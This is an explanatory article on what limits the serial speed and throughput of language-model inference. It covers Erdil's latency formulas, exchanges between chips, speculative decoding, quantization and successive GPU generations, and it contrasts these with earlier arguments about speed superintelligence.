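# How hardware and access to computing power affect the speed of AI systems, and what limits them

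## What speed means for an AI system, and why hardware was expected to raise it

The speed of an AI system is the rate at which it produces output or finishes work, and it depends in part on the chips that run it. Because an AI system is software, its owner can run it on faster chips, or on more of them, without changing the system itself. This can't be done for a human brain, so writers on the future of AI have long counted hardware among the advantages machines might gain over people. The size of this advantage depends on what "speed" means. Better hardware can make one running system answer sooner. It can also let many more systems run at once, which does not shorten the wait for any one answer.

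### Tokens, prompts and answers

Most prominent AI systems today are built around a language model. A language model is a long chain of calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from text during training. Running the model after training is called inference. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI says a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Models that reason before they answer also produce tokens that the user may never see, and these take time too.

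Inference at scale runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's TPUs and wafer-scale processors. A wafer-scale processor occupies a whole disc of silicon, rather than a small piece of one like an ordinary chip.

A language model processes a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it reads the prompt. The chips can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) write that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory access limits the speed of decode. They also write that prefill computation grows steeply with prompt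 length, with a 32,000-token prompt needing four times as much as one half as long. The proportions of prefill and decode vary widely between real requests. In the 2024 records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that they examined, the median coding request had 1,928 prompt tokens and 8 answer tokens, compared with 928 and 41 for the median conversation.

A user notices two delays, the wait for the first token and the gap between later ones. Shortening one may lengthen the other. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism*, compared ways of dividing a model among several GPUs and found that the best choice depends on the length of the prompt and how long the user will tolerate waiting.

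### Serial speed and throughput

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy of a model produces in sequence. A copy is one running stream, working on one task with its own context. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a set of chips produces across all the copies it runs at once. The two differ because operators usually process many requests together in a batch. They do this because, as *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains, decoding a single token for a single copy leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

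Two systems with the same throughput can take different amounts of time to produce an answer. Suppose a group of chips serves 100 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens per second. Serial speed is 50 tokens per second, throughput is 5,000, and a 3,000-token answer takes a minute. If the owner adds a second, identical group running another 100 copies, throughput doubles to 10,000, but the answer still takes a minute. If the owner instead replaces the original chips with ones that double each copy's speed, throughput is also 10,000, and the answer takes only 30 seconds.

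Operators can also raise serial speed on the same chips by accepting a higher cost per token, a tradeoff Ege Erdil describes in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Smaller batches let each copy run faster, but fewer users then split the cost of the machine.

### The early case for a hardware advantage

Before today's language models, Sotala (2012) argued in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that hardware would favour "digital minds", a term that covers both artificial general intelligence and uploads, meaning human minds copied into software. He wrote that a digital mind can upgrade the computer it runs on, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains. His baseline was the minimum hardware that would give such a mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain, and he counted anything above it as a hardware advantage. Nobody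 knew where that minimum lay, and the estimates he collected ranged from 10¹¹ operations per second, for an AI designed without regard to biology, to 10²⁵ for a faithful upload.

Sotala distinguished serial from parallel power. A mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each one of ours and think twice as many thoughts in that time. Small leads would also add up, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking (about 36 days) every year. He argued that this would let it outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources but no such lead. That conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because an extra month of thinking produces a full month of extra progress only if thinking is the only thing that limits the mind's work.

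He was more careful about parallel power, and this part of the paper has held up well. He noted that computers were gaining power mostly by doing more things at once, which helps little with a task that can't be divided into parallel pieces. Amdahl's law quantifies this limit. Extra parallel power might then work more like a larger working memory, letting a system follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision.

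Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom quantified the gap in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Neurons peak at about 200 firings per second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second (2 GHz), ten million times as many. Because neurons are so slow, Bostrom argued, anything the brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred steps in sequence, perhaps only a few dozen, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. Signals inside the brain travel at 120 metres per second or less, while an optical link between processors carries them at the speed of light. But he wrote that the brain still compared favourably with computers in total computing power.

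Bostrom also supplied the term "speed superintelligence", which later writers use. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* paraphrases his definition as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but a much faster pace. The outside world would seem very slow to such a system. Bostrom described two other forms: collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates the difference between adding speed and adding people with the search for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one.

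### What happens between two ticks of the clock

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post of 29 January 2024 on the forum LessWrong, Erdil (2024) argues that the comparison of 200 Hz with 2 GHz does not show that an AI on ordinary chips thinks millions of times faster than a person. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but no useful piece of thinking finishes within one tick. The basic step in a language model is a matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines a large grid of weights with the numbers that represent the text. Nvidia's A100, Erdil's example, can read from its nearest on-chip cache only once every 30 ticks or so. Because of such delays and other overheads, any matrix multiplication on the chip takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic units takes at least about 100 microseconds.

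A model runs these steps in sequence. Erdil assumed about 100 layers with two multiplications each, where each multiplication waits for the result of the one before. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, one pass through the model takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token, so the limit is about 50 sequential tokens per second. The times below are Erdil's, except for the length of a tick, which is calculated from the A100's clock rate of 1.41 GHz.

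| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Smallest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Matrix multiplication with good use of the chip | 100 microseconds | about 141,000 |
| One pass through the model (one token) | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

The same figures allow a rough correction of Bostrom's ratio. A neuron that fires 200 times a second takes 5 milliseconds per step, and an efficient matrix multiplication takes a fiftieth of that. This ratio of 50 at least compares one step of useful work with another, but it doesn't measure thinking speed either, because a neural spike and a matrix multiplication are not the same amount of work.

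Erdil's ceiling of 50 tokens per second is less firm than it looks, though. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take under a millisecond, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second, not counting the time to fetch the weights from memory. Much of the gap between 1,100 and 50 comes from wanting to keep an expensive chip busy. Erdil also remarked that 50 tokens per second is "not too far from human reading speed", but Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at 6 tokens per second. The lead over human writing is larger, since Erdil estimated in the discussion under the post that 50 tokens is perhaps 20 words, while a quick typist manages one word per second.

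Erdil then argued for comparing total operations per second rather than serial speed. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, does about as many on 700 watts. With that capacity, a brain could in principle run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, so Erdil saw "no meaningful sense" in which those models thought faster than people. Total operations are a reasonable guide to how much thinking gets done, but a poor one to how soon an answer comes. One commenter also doubted the estimate itself because it measures the brain's internal activity, and some other process might reach the same results with far fewer operations.

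Measuring speed in tokens also ignores the quality of the output. A smaller model generates tokens faster but reasons less well. GPT-4 took longer than GPT-3.5 to produce each token, yet Erdil would have called GPT-4 the faster thinker on any reasonably difficult task. He pointed out that a pocket calculator would rank above both models if speed were measured by tokens alone.

### The reply from purpose-built hardware

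Several readers accepted Erdil's account of GPUs but denied that it settled much about the future. One of them, an engineer who works on inference accelerators, pointed out that the brain has separate wiring for every connection, while a GPU uses a limited number of arithmetic units to process all of a model's weights in turn. A chip-maker could copy the brain by building a separate multiplying circuit for each weight. The engineer estimated that doing this for a model with 175 billion weights would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and that the model would run at one to two million times the speed of the brain.

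Erdil thought this speculative. A single chip with enough circuits for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, and the time light takes to cross that distance would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. Later layers would still have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer answered that the network would run on thousands of ordinary-sized chips rather than one giant one, with each chip holding part of a layer and optical links connecting them. But the engineer also said that no company was likely to build such a system, because slower systems that share their hardware among many users earn far more from the same silicon and electricity.

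The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Its page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with neurons, which fire at most a hundred times per second. If the work of one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, a machine whose transistors switched a billion times per second would still be 10,000 times faster than a person (1 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100). The supplement presents this as a bound on what physics permits, not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. It notes that scientists don't agree on how many transistors are needed to simulate the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

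On that reading, the supplement and Erdil's post hardly contradict each other. He described language models on the GPUs that companies were renting out in 2024, while the supplement describes a machine nobody has designed, running an algorithm nobody has written. People still disagree about how much of the gap between the two engineers will close, and how. One commenter on the post defended a forecast far below 10,000, that AI will someday do a startup founder's work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where the work depends on waiting for other people. Erdil thought this claim was too loosely defined, but he expected something like it to come true through throughput or better software rather than shorter delays per token.

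Serial speeds have risen well past 50 tokens per second. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (Gwern, 2025) discusses a test in which hardware from Cerebras, a maker of wafer-scale chips, ran a model of 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens per second. That is 30 times Erdil's ceiling, and it came from the kind of specialised hardware his critics had in mind, but it is far short of their factors of 10,000 or a million. Gwern guesses that further specialisation, together with changes to the models, could cut the time for the task in that test from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, though no one has shown this.

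### A faster agent in an unchanged world

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examined how even a very large gain in serial speed would help an agent that interacts with an environment. If both speed up at the same rate, nothing changes between them, and without an outside clock there is no net effect. Speeding up only the agent is equivalent to slowing down its environment. The agent then has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less information per unit of its own time. Hutter suspected that there is a limit to how much anyone can do by thinking longer about the same limited evidence. Speeding up the environment instead can also help. For example, a worker with very slow colleagues would get more done, and be better informed at each decision, if the colleagues sped up.

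For an AI system at work, the environment includes the programs it has to wait for and the people who answer its questions, and a new accelerator speeds up neither. Hutter also distinguished speed from intelligence. If two programs always give the same output for the same input, it is far from clear that the faster one is more intelligent, and he noted that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Using extra computing power to add more agents raises what is called throughput in language models, but not serial speed. The society as a whole may produce more inventions per year, while each member thinks exactly as fast as before.

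A digital mind can upgrade its own system only if a faster chip exists, someone pays for it, and someone allows its use. Sotala wrote of such upgrades as though the mind could simply choose them. In the exchange under Erdil's post, a machine with a separate circuit for every weight of a large model was only a sketch. Buyers may have reason not to pay for the speed, because the same silicon may earn more by serving many slower copies. Permission can't be assumed either, since the engineer who sketched the machine also wanted the production and deployment of such hardware monitored.

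## What limits how fast one copy of a model can run

Better hardware speeds up a copy only if it shortens something the copy has to wait for. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil splits the time between two tokens into parts and gives a formula for each, so a reader can calculate how changing one property of the hardware affects speed. He developed the formulas to study the cost of serving language models, but if cost is ignored, they give the highest serial speed that a given kind of chip allows.

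### One chip

For every token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. The arithmetic comes to about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) for each copy the chip serves. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × copies ÷ operations per second)

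Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so it would need 42.4 milliseconds to read all the weights once, as it must to generate each token. The arithmetic for each token of a single copy would take only 0.14 milliseconds, because the chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Serial speed would therefore be about 24 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

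A chip with ten times the arithmetic power and the same memory would not produce this copy's tokens any faster. It could serve more copies, but the H100 could already serve about 300 before the arithmetic took as long as reading from memory. The example is idealised, since the model wouldn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Many chips, and why there is a best number

In tensor parallelism, each of several chips holds a share of every layer's weights. With n chips, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic each take one nth of the time. But after a matrix multiplication, each chip has only part of the result, and the next multiplication needs all of it. The chips have to add up their partial results and share the total before they can continue, a step called an all-reduce.

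Erdil counts four exchanges per layer. Two are for attention, the step that draws on earlier tokens, and two are for the feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token takes 320 exchanges, one after another.

In the simple version of the model, the chips pass their results around a ring, once to add them up and once to distribute the total. A ring of R chips needs 2(R − 1) hops from neighbour to neighbour, at about 1 microsecond per hop. Not every chip takes part in every exchange, though. With many chips, the efficient way to divide a grid of weights is to cut it along both sides, and each exchange then involves only about √n of the n chips. That gives

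time per token = 2D(√n − 1) + M/n

where M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights (42.4 milliseconds) and D is the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the delay per hop (80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds). The formula leaves out arithmetic because reading takes at least as long up to the 300 copies mentioned above. The figures below come from putting different numbers of H100s into it.

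| Chips | Exchanges (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 219 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 102 |

Adding chips shortens reading time but lengthens exchange time, so the total has a minimum. Setting the derivative to zero puts that minimum at n = (M/D)^(2/3), which is 26 chips for this model. The speed there is 235 tokens per second (Erdil's table has 234). Adding chips beyond that point slows the model down, and at 256 chips it runs at less than half its maximum speed.

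This is well above the 50 tokens per second in Erdil's 2024 post on clock speeds, because each multiplication and the exchange that follows it together take about 13 microseconds. Erdil assumed 100 microseconds for the multiplication alone.

### Why delay matters more than bandwidth

The same formula shows what an upgrade would do. Each row below assumes that the owner also switches to the best number of chips for the new hardware.

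| Hardware | Best number of chips | Tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 as it is | 26 | 235 | – |
| Memory bandwidth doubled | 16 | 308 | 31% |
| Delay per hop halved | 41 | 362 | 54% |
| Both | 26 | 470 | 100% |

Halving the delay helps more because exchanges take up more of the time, 2.6 of the 4.3 milliseconds at the best number of chips. For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly 3 × D^(2/3) × M^(1/3), so an improvement in delay has twice the exponent of the same improvement in bandwidth. Adding chips increases total memory bandwidth, because each chip has its own memory, but it doesn't shorten the hops between chips. Shorter hops make it worthwhile to add chips, which then provide more bandwidth.

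Erdil supports this with one real-world comparison. Chips from the company Groq keep the weights in on-chip memory and have about 24 times the H100's bandwidth, yet in 2024 they ran models only two to three times faster than the quickest service on Nvidia chips. The cube root of 24, about 2.9, falls within that range.

D also falls if the model needs fewer exchanges. Google's PaLM models run attention and the feedforward block side by side instead of in sequence, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. In the formula, this has the same effect as halving the hop delay, so a Llama 3 70B with this design would reach 362 tokens per second on the same hardware. Designers have to choose this layout before training.

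### Bigger models run slower, by about the square root

For other models on H100s, with the best number of chips for each, the simple formula gives 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B (11 chips), 148 for GPT-3 (42 chips) and 86 for PaLM-540B (79 chips). Larger models take longer per token because they have more weights to read and usually more layers, which require more exchanges. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in a family of models from 2022. Under that assumption, time per token grows as the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

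The cleanest check of the rule uses measurements Google researchers published in 2022 for PaLM models running on Google's TPUs. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger models, based on the smallest model's 4. For Nvidia chips, Erdil used 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. Based on that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model, and the measured speed was about 150.

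The second check is weaker than it looks, because outsiders don't know what software tricks a provider uses, and Erdil concluded that the leading provider probably used speculative decoding. The rule also fits the formula it comes from only loosely. From 8 to 70 billion weights, the square root predicts a slowdown of 3.0 times, but the formula gives 4.1. This is because Llama 3 70B has 2.5 times as many layers as Llama 3 8B, while the fourth root would give only 1.7 times as many. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement. Several effects he left out should make large models slower still, but in practice they seem to cancel out.

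The rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and routes each token to 8 of them, so a single copy reads 1/32 of those weights per token. This saving shrinks as the chips serve more copies, because different copies use different experts. If their selections are independent, 32 copies together use about 64% of the experts, and 100 copies use about 96%.

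### Guessing ahead

A language model has to write its tokens in order, but it can check several at once, as it does when processing a prompt, while reading its weights only once. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens. The large model then computes, in one pass, how likely it would have been to write each of them.

The system always accepts a guessed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The output is statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

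Suppose each guess has the same chance a of being accepted, and the small model makes g guesses per round. Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per round is (1 − a^g)/(1 − a), and a round takes one pass of the large model plus g passes of the small one. He estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models and used 0.8 in his examples. At a rate of 0.8, five guesses produce an average of 3.36 tokens per round. If Llama 3 8B guesses for Llama 3 70B, and both run at the top speeds from the simple formula, a round takes 9.45 milliseconds, with 4.27 for the large model's pass and about 1.04 for each of the small model's five passes. The pair then produces about 356 tokens per second, compared with 234 for the large model alone.

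*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which has g + 1 in the exponent where Erdil has g. When every guess is right, the same pass of the large model also produces one more token, which Erdil doesn't count. Including it raises the result in the example to about 390. To account for the work of guessing, the paper compares how much arithmetic the two models do, which overstates the gain in serial speed. Llama 3 8B does about a ninth of the arithmetic of the 70B model, but by Erdil's figures it takes a quarter of the time, because small models spend proportionally more time on exchanges. For five guesses, the calculated speed-up is 2.3 based on arithmetic but only 1.7 based on time.

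Erdil reports a 66% gain in speed for Llama 3 70B at a fixed cost per token, using a fuller version of his model. The set-ups in his table show a smaller gain of 38%, from 69 to 95 tokens per second, at almost the same cost. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, they show speed doubling from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a cost about 12% higher. A bigger model gains more because each pass it avoids would have taken longer.

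More recent tests support the 80% acceptance figure but suggest that acceptance varies a good deal. *SpecPilot* (2026) reports that a system guessing up to eight positions ahead for Qwen3.8-27B on an H100 averaged 4.25 tokens per pass, close to the 4.16 that Erdil's formula gives for eight guesses at 80%. *Speculative Decoding* (2026), which tested several variants in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, found that acceptance varied with the position of the guess, the request and the type of text. It also found that checking the guesses still took more time than making them or any other step.

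*Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much any deterministic guessing algorithm can speed up a large model. The bound depends on how many tokens the system can check in parallel and on the entropy (unpredictability) of the large model's output. Entropy matters because even the best algorithm will often guess wrong when several continuations are about equally likely.

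### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. In the simple formula, halving the bytes per weight has the same effect as doubling memory bandwidth, so Llama 3 70B at 8 bits would reach 308 tokens per second on ordinary H100s. Erdil's rule of thumb is that each halving increases speed by about 26%. His fuller model, which also accounts for the cost of each token, gives 83 tokens per second at 16 bits, 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits, which are increases of 19% and 23%. The number of chips in the most efficient set-up falls from 13 to 7 to 4.

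The gain can be much larger when the smaller weights let a model fit on one chip or in one server. Unlike speculative decoding, quantization changes the model, so it can reduce the quality of the answers. How much depends on the model and the number of bits.

Both methods contributed to one of the faster results on general-purpose chips. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports that one server with eight Blackwell GPUs ran Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. NVIDIA credits a fourfold speedup over its previous Blackwell result to software changes, including 8-bit weights, speculative decoding and merging many small steps into fewer large ones. This is a vendor's account, but Artificial Analysis measured the speed independently, and its data showed no loss of accuracy from 8-bit weights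 on four benchmarks. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so the square-root rule for dense models doesn't apply to its 400 billion weights.

### What the simple formula leaves out

While writing, a model also has to read the key-value cache, which holds stored results for every earlier token in its context. The simple formula leaves this out. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, the cache takes 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens that is 36 gigabytes, which adds about 15% to the 244 gigabytes of weights a single copy has to read. All copies share the weights, but each needs its own cache, so with seven copies at that context length, the caches take as long to read as the weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token but has to do more arithmetic. Arithmetic can matter in ordinary models too. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026),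 which timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, notes that on the small L4, the arithmetic of attention is no longer negligible once the context reaches about 8,000 tokens.

The formula also assumes that the links between chips have unlimited bandwidth. This introduces little error for a single copy, since each exchange carries only a few kilobytes. The assumption fails with 100 copies, where Erdil estimates that the extra data would add about 16 microseconds to every exchange on a server of eight H100s. Even estimates that account for limited bandwidth can be too low. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) calculated that communication among four workstation GPUs would take 1.34 milliseconds per step at its largest batch size, but a profiler measured 3.5 to 5.3 milliseconds in the actual run.

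For one copy running as fast as possible, the simple formula's most important omission is fixed start-up delays. Erdil's fuller model adds 4 microseconds to start each multiplication and 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange. Over the 320 exchanges needed for a token of Llama 3 70B, these delays total 3.5 milliseconds, which would cap the speed at about 290 tokens per second however fast the memory was. For the 8-bit version, the fuller model gives a limit of 189 tokens per second even with speculative decoding, while the simple formula gives 308 without it.

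Newer measurements suggest that Erdil set the delay per exchange too high. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, timed a complete exchange of one kilobyte at 2.5 microseconds on an H100 server and 3.3 microseconds on a B300 server, although the B300 is a much newer chip. For a group of eight chips, Erdil's simple formula gives 3.7 microseconds and his fuller one gives 9, so the simple formula is more accurate, at least for very small messages.

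Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found in *SiFAR* that chips spend between 32% and 62% of each exchange waiting to confirm that the others have their data ready or have finished reading. They removed one of these confirmations by alternating between two memory buffers. To avoid another, they had each chip fetch data without first checking that it was ready, and repeat the exchange if it was not. Combined with having the network switch add up the chips' data, these changes cut the time per exchange by up to 52% and made Llama 3.1 8B 18.6% faster on eight H200s. Part of the delay per hop therefore comes from software, so owners can reduce it on chips they already have.

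The gain was far below the 54% in the table above because exchanges took only 30% of the time per token in that test. Taneja and colleagues had measured 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. Exchanges took about 0.43 of the 1.43 milliseconds. The rest of the work would have taken another 0.34 if it had divided perfectly among the chips. That leaves about 0.66 milliseconds, the largest share, for losses that Erdil's simple formula omits, such as delays within each chip and memory that runs below its rated speed.

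A single chip has such losses too. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new processor, timed seven small models on one B300 running standard vLLM. The time per token was close to 0.17 milliseconds per gigabyte of weights plus a fixed 1.1 milliseconds. The one-chip formula includes no fixed delay. At these rates, a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights spends 29% of its time on the fixed delay, and one with half a billion spends almost 90%. In this set-up, no model, however small, could write more than about 900 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

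Erdil may overestimate the time per token in one respect. He assumes that chips start reading the next weights only after an exchange has finished, but they could load some of them earlier into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. He estimates that about 35 GPUs together have enough of this memory to hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model. If the chips did all their reading during the exchanges, the time per token at that size would fall from 4.4 to 3.1 milliseconds.

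### Studies of the limit

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, asked how fast decoding could become on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Like Erdil, they calculate time per token as the larger of reading time and arithmetic time, plus the delay from exchanges, but they get much higher speeds. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits and a short context, on chips with somewhat more memory bandwidth than an H100, they estimate 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128. Speed is still rising at 128 chips, whereas with Erdil's formula it would have started falling at a much smaller number of chips.

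Almost all of the disagreement comes from the delay assumed for each exchange between chips. Davies and colleagues count three exchanges per layer and assume that each takes 0.2 microseconds in groups of up to 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in any larger group. In Erdil's formula, an exchange among 128 chips takes about 20 microseconds, and the time grows with the square root of the number of chips. If the delay is fixed, each added chip shortens the reading without lengthening the exchanges, so there is no best number of chips. Davies and colleagues instead set a limit of 128, arguing that exchanges among more chips would take too long.

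For small groups, the measurements support Erdil. Wang and colleagues recorded 2.5 microseconds on H100s, more than ten times the 0.2 that the limit study took from specialised low-delay chips. Using 2.5 in the study's formula lowers the speed on eight chips from 486 to about 380. For large groups, the answer depends on the wiring. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a program that simulates inference, uses a start-up delay that grows only slightly as chips are added, and its formula closely fits measurements on two kinds of link used in Nvidia servers. If this also held for larger groups, adding chips would make speed level off rather than fall. Erdil's fuller model instead adds 10 microseconds each time the number of servers in an exchange doubles. The number of chips he finds best is therefore a fair guide for chips spread over several ordinary servers, but too low for a large group with uniformly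 fast links.

The number of exchanges matters less. Erdil counts four per layer, while Taneja and colleagues and *KernelSight-LM* count two. An operator using only a few chips can split each weight matrix along one dimension instead of two, which saves two exchanges per layer but requires every chip to take part in each remaining exchange.

The two studies agree more closely about memory bandwidth than their conclusions suggest. Davies and colleagues write that quadrupling bandwidth makes a copy about three times as fast, while Erdil's formula gives only 1.7 times for Llama 3 70B. But the threefold speedup requires the 0.2-microsecond delay. With a delay of 1.5 microseconds, the formula from Davies and colleagues gives 1.8 times for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips. Like Erdil, they find that adding bandwidth helps less after the first doubling or two, because the exchanges then take up most of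 the time.

The limit study's results for mixture-of-experts models are too pessimistic for a single copy. It gives DeepSeek-V3 52 tokens per second on eight chips, the speed expected if the chips read all 671 billion weights for every token, even though one copy uses only a few of the experts. The same method would give a 400-billion-weight model such as Llama 4 Maverick about 90 tokens per second on eight chips, but NVIDIA reports more than 1,000. Reading only the experts in use and guessing several tokens ahead can both narrow that gap, but the study doesn't account for either.

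Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware could take a single user past 2,000 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or methods that produce more tokens in parallel. By their count, Llama 3 70B needs 240 exchanges between chips per token, which take 0.36 milliseconds in total at 1.5 microseconds each. Even with infinitely fast memory, these delays would limit the model to about 2,800 passes per second, so each pass would have to yield at least 3.6 tokens to reach 10,000. The system in *SpecPilot* yields more than 3.6 tokens per pass on one H100, but making the guesses also takes time, and the 1.5-microsecond delay across 128 chips is assumed rather than measured.

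## What newer and specialised chips add to speed

Each new generation of GPU raises the serial speed of a given model only modestly. Erdil used his fuller model to calculate the highest speed that Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights, could reach on three generations of Nvidia chips. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by his assumed rental prices of $0.42, $1.50 and $2.10 per chip per hour.

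| Chip | Top speed (tokens per second) | Chips at that speed | Rent for the group per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 | 102 | $43 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 | $48 |
| H100 | 152 | 24 | $50 |

Top speed rises by 26% from the V100 to the A100 and by 15% from the A100 to the H100, while the number of chips falls by three-quarters overall. Below top speed, Erdil's rule of thumb is that each generation adds about 25% to serial speed at the same cost per token and halves the number of chips needed.

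Much of the reason is fixed start-up delays, which better memory and more arithmetic units don't shorten. On 24 H100s, these delays account for 3.5 of the 6.6 milliseconds it takes to generate each token.

Erdil's figures are calculated, and he left open whether the next generation, Blackwell, would continue the trend. Wang and colleagues found that the delay for a small exchange between chips was somewhat longer on Blackwell-generation B300s than on H100s.

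In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured the tradeoff on one B300 between the number of copies and the speed of each. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a context of about 16,000 tokens and varied the number of users. The speeds per copy below are their totals divided by the number of copies.

| Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second | Energy per token (millijoules) |
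|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 445 | 445 | 994 |
| 4 | 321 | 1,284 | 459 |
| 8 | 229 | 1,830 | 382 |
| 16 | 147 | 2,346 | 347 |

Running sixteen copies instead of one, the B300 produces five times as many tokens and uses about a third of the energy per token, but each copy runs at a third of the speed. An owner who buys a better GPU can use the improvement to run each copy faster or to run more copies at the old speed. The two developers are proposing a rival chip and used standard serving software, so a well-tuned B300 would probably do better.

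Nvidia's claims for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are mostly about throughput. Rubin's main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. StorageReview, a trade site, reports Nvidia's claim that the platform delivers up to 10 times as much inference throughput per watt as Blackwell. A later Nvidia chart, which StorageReview also describes, puts the gain at up to 30 times for coding agents with contexts of 140,000 tokens. Both figures are Nvidia's own, and neither measures how fast one copy of a model runs.

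### Keeping the weights on the chip

A GPU stores a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and fetches them again for every token. Cerebras and Groq designed chips that instead hold the weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the processor itself. SRAM needs far more silicon per byte, so even a large chip holds little of it.

A Cerebras wafer covers 46,225 square millimetres and holds 44 GB of memory, according to Cerebras (2026). Nvidia obtained Groq's technology through a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells a Groq-designed chip, the LP30. The LP30 holds roughly 0.5 GB, compared with 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The table shows how many of each are needed to hold the weights of three open models at one byte per weight.

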